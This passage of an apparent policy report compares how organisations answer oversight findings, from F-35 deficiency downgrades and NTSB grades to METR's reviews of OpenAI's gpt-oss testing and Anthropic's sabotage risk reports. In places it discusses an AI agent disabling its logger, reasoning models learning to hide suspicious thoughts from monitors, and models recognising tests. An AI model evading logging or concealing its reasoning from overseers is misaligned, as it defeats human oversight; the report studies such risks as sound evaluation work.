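In January 2018 the F-35 had 111 open Category 1 (critical) deficiencies and 855 in Category 2, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2019). The programme had to resolve the critical ones before starting operational testing, the trials that show whether an aircraft is fit for combat. It started those trials in December with 13 critical deficiencies and almost 900 in Category 2. The number of critical deficiencies had fallen by 88%, but the total by only about 5%. Engineers had resolved nearly 50 of the critical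 ones, and officials had moved more than 50 others into Category 2.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) obtained the minutes of one meeting where this happened. POGO's *F-35 Program Cutting Corners to "Complete" Development* describes how a review board downgraded 19 Category 1 deficiencies on 4 June 2018, ten of them with no plan for a repair. In one, the radio beacon that identifies the aircraft didn't automatically send a distress signal when the pilot ejected. In another, pilots couldn't confirm which target coordinates a guided bomb had stored, a danger to friendly troops nearby. The board followed the test engineers' advice in a few cases, but POGO found no justification in the minutes for most of the others. Only one person at the meeting came from the combat units that would fly the aircraft.

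*Watchdog Slams F-35 Program for Taking Shortcuts That Could Harm Troops* (Harkins, 2018) reports that, according to the programme office, the board met regularly, based its ratings on data and had the military users' approval. POGO suspected that officials wanted to meet a deadline. That is plausible, but the minutes don't prove it.

Lowering a rating is the right decision when the problem has become less dangerous. Defense News' *The Pentagon has cut the number of serious F-35 technical flaws* (2020) followed up on 13 serious flaws that Defense News had reported a year earlier. Five were closed, three were still open, and officials had downgraded the other five after taking steps to reduce their effects. The ten downgrades without a plan are harder to defend, unless the testers had originally rated those flaws too severely.

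The auditors' own records have a similar weakness. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) recommended that the Defense Department resolve all critical deficiencies before moving to full-rate production. GAO now lists that recommendation as "Closed – Implemented", with a note that eight Category 1 deficiencies were still open in July 2021. The production decision was yet to come, so the department still had time to resolve them, but GAO closed the recommendation without waiting for it to do so. GAO's 77% implementation rate therefore includes at least one recommendation that the department hadn't fully carried out.

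An AI developer would have the same temptation if serious findings could delay a release. It could reclassify the logger finding from "evasion of oversight" to "incomplete records" without changing the agent. The change would be easier to spot if the record showed the evaluator's original rating next to the new one, who changed it, and why.

### Random inspections in California

The best evidence that formal oversight can prevent harm comes from workplace safety. California's regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which allowed a fair comparison with those not chosen. Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so without random selection, inspected workplaces could look more dangerous even if inspections made them safer.

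*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared workplaces inspected at random with similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but didn't. Each group had 409 workplaces, and the injury data came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injury rates fall by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study gives its margins of error in logarithms, which convert to plausible ranges of about 2% to 16% for the drop in the injury rate and 8% to 40% for the drop in cost. It found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to go out of business.

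Compensation claims miss injuries that workers don't report, and an inspection might change how many they report. But counting claims is a much better test than counting closed findings, because it measures how many people got hurt.

The benefit doesn't seem to be limited to California. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial by the same researchers of a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. In a 2023 paper, they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of about 9%.

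These studies tested inspection as a whole. An inspector visits the site, can order repairs and can impose fines, and any of these might have caused the improvement. So the studies don't show that a duty to reply in writing would have helped by itself. Inspectors also have an easier job than AI evaluators in one respect, because a missing guard on a saw is easy to see.

#### Companies that adopt ISO 9001

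Supporters of quality systems can also point to ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management from which the medical device standard developed. Companies adopt it voluntarily, usually pay an outside auditor to certify them, and must take corrective action when they fall short of it. A 2010 study by Levine and Toffel of nearly 1,000 Californian companies compared adopters with similar companies that hadn't adopted the standard. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, with no fall in total injury costs.

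This is weaker evidence than the inspection studies because companies were not assigned the standard at random, and those already well run may be more likely to seek a certificate. The study also measured harm to workers, whereas ISO 9001 is mainly about product quality. The result is some evidence that such systems are more than ritual, but the change in injuries was small and gives little reason to rely on a certificate for safety.

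### Inspecting the fix

The clearest difference between California and Geismar is that an inspector with legal powers went into the California workplaces and looked for hazards. At Geismar, the company decided for itself that it had fixed the problem, and for three years nobody compared its records with the equipment. In Hong Kong's hospitals, someone followed up, but a completed training session could count as progress whether or not it made patients safer. These cases suggest that checks are most useful when they are independent and examine the danger itself. The evidence is tentative because the settings differ in many other ways and no study has randomly assigned which fixes were inspected.

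Inspecting every fix would be expensive, but spot checks are reliable only when many fixes are bad. Suppose a developer closes 40 findings and an evaluator retests ten of them, chosen at random. If eight of the 40 fixes don't work, the evaluator has about a 92% chance of picking at least one bad fix, so spot checks are good at exposing a developer that habitually closes findings too early. If only one fix is bad, the chance of picking it is 25%. A 75% chance of missing it may be acceptable for a minor finding, but at Geismar a single bad fix was enough to kill two people, so the fix for each of the most serious findings needs its own check.

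Retesting an AI model is also less conclusive than inspecting a valve. Suppose the developer's repair has reduced the logger problem, but the agent still switches off the log in 1% of tasks. An evaluator who runs 20 new tasks has an 18% chance of seeing this at least once. With 200 tasks, the chance rises to 87%.

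## What organisations do when they may refuse a recommendation

A retest can show whether a repair worked, but there is nothing to retest when a developer decides not to make one. Several regimes outside AI already let organisations refuse recommendations, and their records give some idea of whether organisations refuse mistaken recommendations or just expensive ones. The regimes differ most in who decides whether the reasons for refusing are good enough.

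| Regime | Time to reply | Who judges a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard reviews at US chemical plants | "Timely", with no set number of days | The employer, and a government inspector if one checks |
| US transport accident investigations | 90 days for the Department of Transportation | The investigators, who publish a grade |
| Audits of very large online platforms in the EU | One month | The European Commission, if it chooses to act |
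| Meta's Oversight Board | 60 days | The Board, which publishes its own count |
| UK corporate governance code | Each annual report | Shareholders |
| Coroners' reports in England and Wales | 56 days | Nobody in particular |

### Four grounds for declining

The 2006 hazard review at the Geismar plant took place under a federal rule on dangerous chemical processes, 29 CFR 1910.119. Paragraph (e)(5) requires employers to resolve the review team's recommendations in a timely manner, document how they did it and keep a written schedule for the work. An employer can resolve a recommendation without adopting it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, accepts a refusal if the employer can document, in writing and on adequate evidence, at least one of four conditions. Primatech's *Regulatory Requirements for PHA Recommendations* (2018), a paper from a safety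 consultancy, lists them:

1. The review team's analysis got an important fact wrong.
2. Neither the employer's staff nor its contractors' workers need the measure for their health and safety.
3. Some other measure would protect people well enough.
4. Carrying out the recommendation isn't feasible.

Most of these grounds could apply to the logger finding. The developer could use the first if the evaluator's instructions had told the agent to stop any process it liked. It could use the third if, instead of moving the logger to another machine, it removed the agent's permission to stop the logger. It could use the fourth for a customer who runs the agent on a single computer with no network. Expense isn't on the list, although a company could try to claim that an expensive change is infeasible.

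The second ground would need rewriting because it covers only workers, and most of the people an AI agent might harm are customers or strangers. As it stands, a developer could use it to decline almost any recommendation.

An employer that rejects a recommendation must also tell the review team that made it, and must deal promptly with anything the team recommends in response. The rule, as published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), also gives employees and their representatives access to the hazard analyses.

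The company at Geismar accepted the 2006 recommendation carelessly. A written refusal might have been safer, because anyone who argued that standby equipment didn't need pressure relief would have had to find evidence for this and show it to the team.

Little is known about how employers in general use the four grounds for refusal. Companies keep the refusals in their own files. OSHA's inspectors see some of them, but OSHA doesn't publish a count.

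### Grades for replies to accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Its recommendations are non-binding, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days and to give reasons if it refuses. The NTSB then grades each reply and publishes the grade.

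NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen grades for replies to its recommendations. A reply is acceptable if the recipient did what the Board asked or met the same objective another way. The Board marks a recommendation "Closed—Reconsidered" if the recipient persuades it that refusing was justified, for example by showing that the recommended action wouldn't work or would create other problems, that it was already complying, or that the Board had written to the wrong organisation. If the Board rejects the reasons but still hopes to change the recipient's mind, it marks the recommendation "Open—Unacceptable Response". When it gives up, it marks it "Closed—Unacceptable Action". There is a separate grade for recipients who never answer. The CSB, which investigated Geismar, grades replies in much the same way.

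The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The rate has hardly changed in decades. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts it at 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008. These figures appear to be running totals, so the rate could stay steady even if acceptance varied widely from year to year. With 15,000 recommendations already in the count, if recipients rejected all 150 that the NTSB closed in a year, the rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

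Results for a single year are more informative. In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, which makes 90% acceptable. (The web page NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* has lower counts for the same year, 67 and 9, but nearly the same ratio.)

Even the 90% figure overstates how well recipients comply, because it excludes recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, another 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with unacceptable replies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 60 of these, compared with nine FAA recommendations that the Board closed as acceptable during the year. An agency can refuse a recommendation for a decade without affecting its closure figures, as long as the Board keeps the recommendation open. InvestigateTV's *Up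 in the Air* looked at 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that the Board had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after a later crash.

#### Replies that the Board didn't believe

The grades are most useful when a recipient says it has complied but hasn't. After one accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to remind its inspectors of existing guidance on airlines going through upheavals such as a merger or bankruptcy. The FAA answered that it had described the accident in a daily broadcast to all its employees and considered the matter complete. The NTSB pointed out that the broadcast predated the recommendation and didn't stress the guidance.

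In another case, the Board recommended that the Coast Guard bring its post-accident testing of civilian staff into line with a federal regulation. The Coast Guard listed several updated policies and asked the Board to close the recommendation. The Board read the policies and found that the Coast Guard still didn't require alcohol tests for civilian staff. If the Board had to accept recipients' claims without checking them, both recommendations would now count as fixed.

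#### Seventeen years of asking

A bad grade doesn't force anyone to act. Since 2008 the NTSB has urged the FAA to get aircraft equipped with ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a collision. The FAA's main rule on the technology, written in 2010, required most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their positions but not to receive other aircraft's, partly because the FAA thought the receiving technology wasn't mature enough to mandate.

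On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, told senators that ADS-B In would have given the helicopter's pilots, who had no audible alert, one 48 seconds before the collision. The jet's crew would have had 59 seconds of warning instead of 19.5.

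Jennifer Homendy chairs the NTSB and was pressing for a law to require the equipment, so she had reason to put the case strongly. The FAA's position may also have been defensible in 2010, but it became harder to defend as the equipment improved. By the time of the hearing, American Airlines had fitted it to more than 300 aircraft. A refusal based on cost or immature technology can go out of date, and the NTSB's system didn't make the FAA revisit this one in time. WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) reports that in July 2026, six months after the Board issued 50 recommendations about the collision, Homendy complained that the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the gaps behind it.

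### Online platforms and their auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a disposition requirement for technology companies. An independent auditor checks each year whether each very large platform or search engine complies with the act, and recommends measures wherever its opinion is less than fully positive. Article 37(6) gives the company one month to adopt an audit implementation report. If the company declines a recommendation, it must justify this in the report and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance. The Commission's template has separate boxes for the justification and the alternative measures.

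Companies seem to refuse recommendations less often than one might expect. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), which covers Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping, contains no outright refusal in its replies on terms and conditions, reports of illegal content, recommendation systems and the first part of risk assessment.

Some of Google's replies report a definite fix. Google Play had accidentally switched off a way to report illegal e-books and audiobooks in its Android app, and it switched this back on in June 2025, which anyone with an Android phone can check. Other replies accept the recommendation but commit Google to little. The auditor, EY, found that 23 of YouTube's policies were not available in two of the EU's official languages. YouTube promised to assess the policies and then make changes "to the extent necessary and appropriate", which lets YouTube decide what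 is necessary.

The response closest to a refusal concerned people who use YouTube on a computer without a channel, who couldn't report certain illegal content from the page itself. EY thought YouTube complied with the law anyway, but its recommendation said YouTube "should consider" changing this. YouTube answered that it was considering the change and that these users could already complain through a web form. The form would have been a good reason to decline, much like OSHA's third ground, but YouTube neither declined nor agreed. EY had little basis to object, because it had only asked YouTube to consider the change. The reviewers at Geismar had likewise asked Williams only to "consider" locking the valves open.

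Judging by Google's figures, the yearly audit seems to lead to fixes. EY reached 21 negative conclusions, and Google reports that it had dealt with 18 by the time it replied. It had fixed 11 during the audit, nine of which related to the previous year's audit. The quality of the fixes is harder to judge. In two of 30 cases that EY sampled, three Google services hadn't told people how to challenge a decision. Google blamed human error, refreshed its internal guidelines and improved its quality checks. Researchers who grade hospitals' fixes would probably rate refreshing the guidelines as a weak one.

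KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of obligations with a negative opinion fell from 11% in the first round of audits to 6% in the second. Nineteen of the 23 services still had a negative opinion overall, because one failed obligation is enough for that. KPMG also found little evidence of lasting repairs in how platforms notify people of their decisions on reported content. The two rounds didn't cover quite the same services, since four were new in the second, and KPMG has an interest in the results because it audits TikTok.

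Platforms may refuse few recommendations because the auditors ask for little that a platform would want to refuse. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY copied the text of the law as its test for Facebook and used Facebook's own definitions where the law was vague. For example, the law requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way, and Facebook takes that to mean within 72 hours, so it has little need to reject advice based on that standard.

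#### X changes its auditor

In the first audit of X, formerly Twitter, FTI Consulting examined obligations that the Commission was already investigating, which the big accounting firms had mostly skipped. Holznagel quotes FTI as saying it had "not seen evidence" that X's risk assessments were robust and effective. X had to reply, and in an entry in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) it marked the box for refusals "Not applicable".

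X then hired another auditor, BDO. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, argues that X did this instead of working on FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons for the change, but the new audit left it with much less to answer. BDO gave no opinion on ten obligations under investigation, saying it hadn't seen enough of the Commission's evidence, and made no recommendations on the rest. The report that X (2025) adopted in response has ten entries, each marked "Not applicable" under measures, refusals and alternatives. BDO (2025) gave no assurance on X's replies either.

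On 5 December 2025, three months after X adopted its replies, the Commission fined it €120 million. The sum appears in the accounts described in the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m* (2026). The Commission fined X for the misleading design of its blue check mark, for its advertising archive and for its treatment of researchers who wanted data. BDO had given no opinion on the obligations covering these three areas. X had answered everything its auditor asked, but its replies did not mention the breaches.

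### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations don't. Meta has committed to answering the recommendations in public within 60 days. It may agree to a recommendation in full or in part, say that it already does what the Board wants, promise to look into it, or take no further action.

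The Board keeps its own tally instead of relying on Meta's labels. It looks for published evidence that Meta has carried out each recommendation, and puts promises without such evidence in a separate category. By the Board's count in 2025, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That figure includes recommendations still in progress, which the NTSB would leave open, so it is not comparable with the NTSB's 82%.

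Meta sometimes refuses the Board's recommendations. In December 2022 the Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, promised to assess one and declined five. It declined, for example, to publicly label some of the accounts in the programme, arguing that a label could make them targets for attackers. Outsiders can examine that argument, for instance by checking whether accounts that already have a verification badge are attacked more often.

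In 2023, the Board recommended that Meta suspend the accounts of Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, for six months, after he threatened his opponents with violence in a video. Meta took down the video but refused to suspend the accounts, because it concluded that a suspension would not be consistent with its policies. This reason is much harder for an outsider to check, because Meta writes and interprets those policies.

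### Explanations that nobody grades

Listed companies in Britain have worked under a "comply or explain" rule since the 1990s. They must follow a code of good governance or tell their shareholders why they haven't. For example, the code recommends that a chair leave within nine years of joining the board. A company that departs from the code can offer a real reason or an excuse, just like an organisation that refuses a finding. The two cases differ because a finding identifies a fault in a particular organisation, while the code is general advice.

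Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. More of them complied with the governance code over time. Those that didn't comply often gave generic explanations, and shareholders seemed to tolerate this. The researchers concluded that both companies and shareholders followed the letter of the code but not its spirit.

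In a companion paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno asked whether the quality of an explanation mattered. Companies that departed from the code because of genuine circumstances performed better than all the others, including those that complied in full. This is some evidence against treating every refusal as a bad sign, and against a rule that would have forced those companies to comply. It doesn't prove that a good refusal improves a business, since well-run companies may write better explanations.

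The explanations were still a problem a decade later. In 2021 the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, published advice on improving them. It wanted companies to give the background, a convincing rationale, the risks and what they were doing about them, and a date by which they meant to comply. A board that keeps its chair for a tenth year could write that she has valuable experience, but the same could be said of most chairs. Shareholders could hold the board to a more specific explanation, such as that she will stay until a merger closes in June and that the search for her successor began in March.

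Coroners in England and Wales have even less power over the replies they receive. A coroner who investigates a death and sees a risk of more deaths must send a report to whoever could reduce that risk, often a hospital or a government department. The coroner's report normally describes the concern and leaves the remedy to the recipient, which makes it a finding without a recommendation in the terms used here. The recipient has 56 days to set out what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it proposes to do nothing.

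After that the process mostly stops. The coroner has no power to rule that a reply is inadequate, and the regulations set no penalty for not replying. Researchers at the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project that collects the reports, have found many with no published reply, although some recipients may have sent replies that were never published. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of organisations that hadn't replied. This may produce more replies, but it puts no pressure on an organisation that sends a useless reply on time. The charity INQUEST, which supports bereaved families, has campaigned for a national body to follow up coroners' recommendations.

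### Telling a sound refusal from a defensive one

Readers can rarely see why an organisation refused, and a company with a selfish motive may still have a good argument, so it is more practical to look at what the refusal commits the organisation to. A sound refusal addresses the specific problem and rests on factual claims that could turn out to be wrong, while a defensive one usually gives the reader nothing to test.

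The FAA provides an example of each. US airlines let children under two fly on an adult's lap, and the NTSB has long wanted every child to have a seat and a restraint. In 2005 the FAA declined to require this. It argued that if parents had to buy another ticket, some families would drive instead, which is far more dangerous than flying.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman had tested that argument independently in 2003. They estimated that compulsory restraints would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in American air crashes, and that extra road deaths would outweigh this if more than about 5% to 10% of the families switched to driving. The NTSB doubted that so many would switch, and it may have been right. But both sides knew the dispute depended on that share, and anyone with good data on how families travel could help settle it.

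The FAA's reply about sightseeing flights was much weaker. In 2019 the NTSB recommended a single set of national safety standards for all commercial air tours, because some operators could fly under looser rules meant for private flying. According to the NTSB's summary, the FAA defended its interpretation of the term "aerial work". It had made almost the same defence in its replies to two related recommendations, only one of which was about that definition. It also mentioned a new rule requiring air tour operators to run safety management systems. The Board replied that such a system is no substitute for national standards and does not close the exception. It isn't clear from the summary whether the FAA wanted to spare operators the expense, so calling the refusal defensive is partly a guess. Still, the FAA never explained why passengers on these flights should have less protection.

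The same test would work on the logger finding. "We take logging seriously and consider our controls adequate" gives an evaluator nothing specific to check. "The agent stopped the logger only when it had administrator rights, and no customer can grant those" is a claim that an evaluator with the right access could disprove in an afternoon.

The number of refusals is also worth watching. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 recommendations and ten are mistaken. A developer that refuses 30 has refused at least 20 good ones, though it may have a better fix for some of them. A developer that refuses none isn't necessarily more responsible, because it is either making ten pointless or harmful changes or agreeing to them with no plan to carry them out, as federal agencies sometimes do with their auditors' recommendations.

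A rule without a right to refuse would push developers to follow mistaken recommendations or to disguise their objections as compliance. Had the NTSB's recommendations been binding, the FAA would have had to require child seats on planes. Some families might then have driven instead, and more children might have died on the roads than the seats saved in the air. AI evaluators will probably be wrong more often than accident investigators. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no clause for refusals, so a developer that spotted such a mistake would have to present its objection as a plan for corrective action.

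## How AI developers have answered outside findings so far

AI developers have answered some outside findings in public, though no law required them to. The fullest record comes from OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, because the company and one of its reviewers each published an account of how OpenAI handled the reviewer's recommendations. The two accounts agree on most of what happened but give different totals.

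### The gpt-oss review

gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. OpenAI can correct a fault in ChatGPT after release, but it can't take back copies of a downloaded model. Nor can it stop their owners from fine-tuning them (training them further) to remove the refusals that OpenAI built in.

To anticipate what an attacker could do, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with unsafe requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It then tested whether they reached "High" capability, a level in its safety framework that calls for safeguards against severe harm, and concluded that they did not.

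A weak attack would make any model look safe, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its attack method. The reviewers were METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, details of the training data, and an hour to ask the paper's authors questions.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' advice, told METR which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for declining the rest. By METR's account, OpenAI gave every recommendation a disposition, though no rule required it to.

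#### Two changes to the biology tests

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model reads a laboratory procedure containing a mistake, is told what went wrong in the experiment, and has to say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was close to the High level, had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests but fallen short on ProtocolQA. Misleading ProtocolQA scores could therefore easily lead OpenAI to misjudge whether a model had reached the High level.

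METR asked for further checks on the test's reliability. OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated how well models did, and reran all the models. It also built a new test of the same skill from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. These procedures were not available online, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Every model scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, which OpenAI had set as its marker.

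METR also wanted OpenAI to train its simulated attacker on material more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into biology procedures and added the results to the training data. The change was substantive because a stronger attacker could have pushed the model above the median expert's ProtocolQA score of 42% just before launch. Every model stayed below that score.

#### Three refusals

In the model card, OpenAI also lists three high-urgency recommendations that it declined, with a sentence or two of explanation for each.

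One reviewer wanted every test to give the model several attempts and count the best one. OpenAI replied that it had run some of these experiments elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating them all. The reply gives no figures that a reader could check, though OpenAI may well be right.

Another recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High, because it captures real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test provided a unique safety signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Whether keeping the test is the cautious choice depends on how OpenAI uses it. If a model has to beat the experts on every test to count as High, dropping the one that models fail would put more models in the High category.

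OpenAI also declined a third recommendation, to measure how much gpt-oss would add for an attacker who put each question to a stronger closed model and turned to gpt-oss only when that model refused. It replied that its closed models had almost never refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in testing, so gpt-oss would have few gaps to fill and the result would reveal little about truly malicious requests. This is the best of the three answers because a reviewer with access could check it by counting the refusals.

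These three refusals probably weren't responses to METR, which considers all six of its urgent recommendations at least partly addressed. The totals point the same way. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and adopted 11. If nine of those were METR's, it adopted two of the other reviewers' five and declined three. (The urgent ones don't quite add up. OpenAI counted 12, and subtracting METR's six leaves six, one more than the others made in total, so the two organisations must have labelled or grouped at least one item differently.)

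By its own count, OpenAI also declined eight of METR's recommendations. It explained its reasons to METR but did not publish them, so outsiders can judge only three of its 11 refusals.

#### Nine adopted, or eight

METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The discrepancy probably comes from one item, METR's urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model High.

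OpenAI listed this recommendation as implemented, saying it had clarified the criteria. METR counted it as only partly addressed. OpenAI had explained why it kept ProtocolQA but had not published which expert scores a model would need to exceed. OpenAI described its decision as "a holistic process" that also considers possible threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them.

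If a company fixes a threshold in advance, it can't see a score of 48% and then decide that danger starts at 50%. Outsiders can rely on the threshold only if someone other than the company has a copy. METR accepts that thresholds may need to change as new tests appear, and suggests sharing the current version with the public or reviewers before each evaluation.

Here are the same answers, counted in five ways:

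| Who counted | Recommendations | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All reviewers' | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| OpenAI | All reviewers', urgent only | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| OpenAI, as METR reports it | METR's | 9 of 17 | 53% |
| METR | METR's | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| METR | METR's, urgent only | 5 of 6 | 83% |

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of six urgent recommendations and three of the 11 others. Putting the urgent ones first is sensible, and Developer B did the reverse with its hundred findings. A company could honestly advertise the last figure, and a critic the one above it, but neither describes OpenAI's choices very well.

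#### What the reviewers were allowed to recommend

OpenAI's guidelines limited the recommendations it would consider to extra tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. Recommendations also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations for mitigations, meaning measures to reduce the danger. METR suggested a mitigation anyway, at low priority, and OpenAI didn't adopt it.

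A company with a launch date has good reason to ask for advice it can use in time, but the limits can also raise the adoption rate. If METR had made ten more recommendations that would each have taken three months, and OpenAI had refused them all, OpenAI's nine adoptions would have been 33% of the total instead of 53%. A legal duty to answer could give developers a reason to set tighter limits.

OpenAI also asked the reviewers a narrow question. It didn't ask METR whether it should release the model, or what might happen if someone retrained it with far more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined. The review would not have covered, for example, a biology start-up that retrained the model with those resources and published the result.

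METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions but made one material edit. In describing how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. Readers therefore have less evidence about that request, which is the item the two organisations counted differently.

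In its evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it understood such reviews to be checks for confidential material. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has asked METR to criticise its written safety arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's Claude models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with METR's review and an internal review.

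METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists weaknesses in the report's argument. It calls a weakness "significant" if it creates real doubt about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. According to the review, an earlier version contained six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version contained three and nine. Some of those 12 were new, so METR had dropped more than half of the original 23 as Anthropic revised its report over about two months.

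The most valuable correction came after METR asked Anthropic how much its training had penalised reasoning models for writing down suspicious thoughts. These models write out their thinking before they answer, and Anthropic relies partly on reading this text to catch bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out, and the text will look cleaner than it should. Anthropic first said that it had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible.

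Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information about how it had dealt with such pressure in several models. It also proposed steps to avoid it in future models. Anthropic's first answer would have met a requirement only to send METR a written reply, but the mistake came to light through the follow-up question.

METR had few other ways to catch such errors. It asked to check for inconsistencies by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

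#### Six days in 2026

The next review went faster. On 25 February 2026, METR sent Anthropic draft comments on the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and it received a revised report on 3 March. As a result, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

The issues that disappeared were mostly gaps in reasoning. For example, METR had wanted Anthropic to state more clearly, ideally in testable form, which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Most of the significant remaining issues would have taken new research to settle. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise some of Anthropic's tests as artificial, in which case good behaviour in them proves little. It also wanted direct measurements of how well the model could reason without revealing its thoughts.

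One of the remaining issues looks much easier to fix. The 2025 report's conclusions explicitly depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. METR wanted that condition restored in the 2026 report and still listed its absence as a significant issue after the revision. Anthropic's reason for leaving it out does not appear in the published record.

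METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions of the report and recommends that readers use the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. The second review lists the issues METR removed. Outsiders can therefore follow individual findings from one version to the next, which they can't do with OpenAI's totals for gpt-oss. Anthropic kept a general right to veto publication, but METR reports only one change at Anthropic's request, to wording that revealed too much about how the company trains its models.

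#### A survey of sixteen people

METR then reviewed another Anthropic argument, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it in Anthropic's report inadequate. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

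Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

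Five employees had initially given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had already raised this in March as a minor issue, because a follow-up from the company might pressure people to change their minds. When METR looked again, it found a significant problem. One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short.

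METR prepared two versions of this review as well. The later version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), omits the issue of the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR closed the finding before the correction was made, but said it would publish a further review if the revised report contained changes that affected its opinions.

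The more damaging criticisms remained unresolved. Correcting the count takes one sentence, but an answer of "below 50%" doesn't show that a risk is very low, so Anthropic would have to run a better survey or find other evidence. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", asking more people, and removing wording that might lead employees to understate what the model can do.

### Flaws that government testers found

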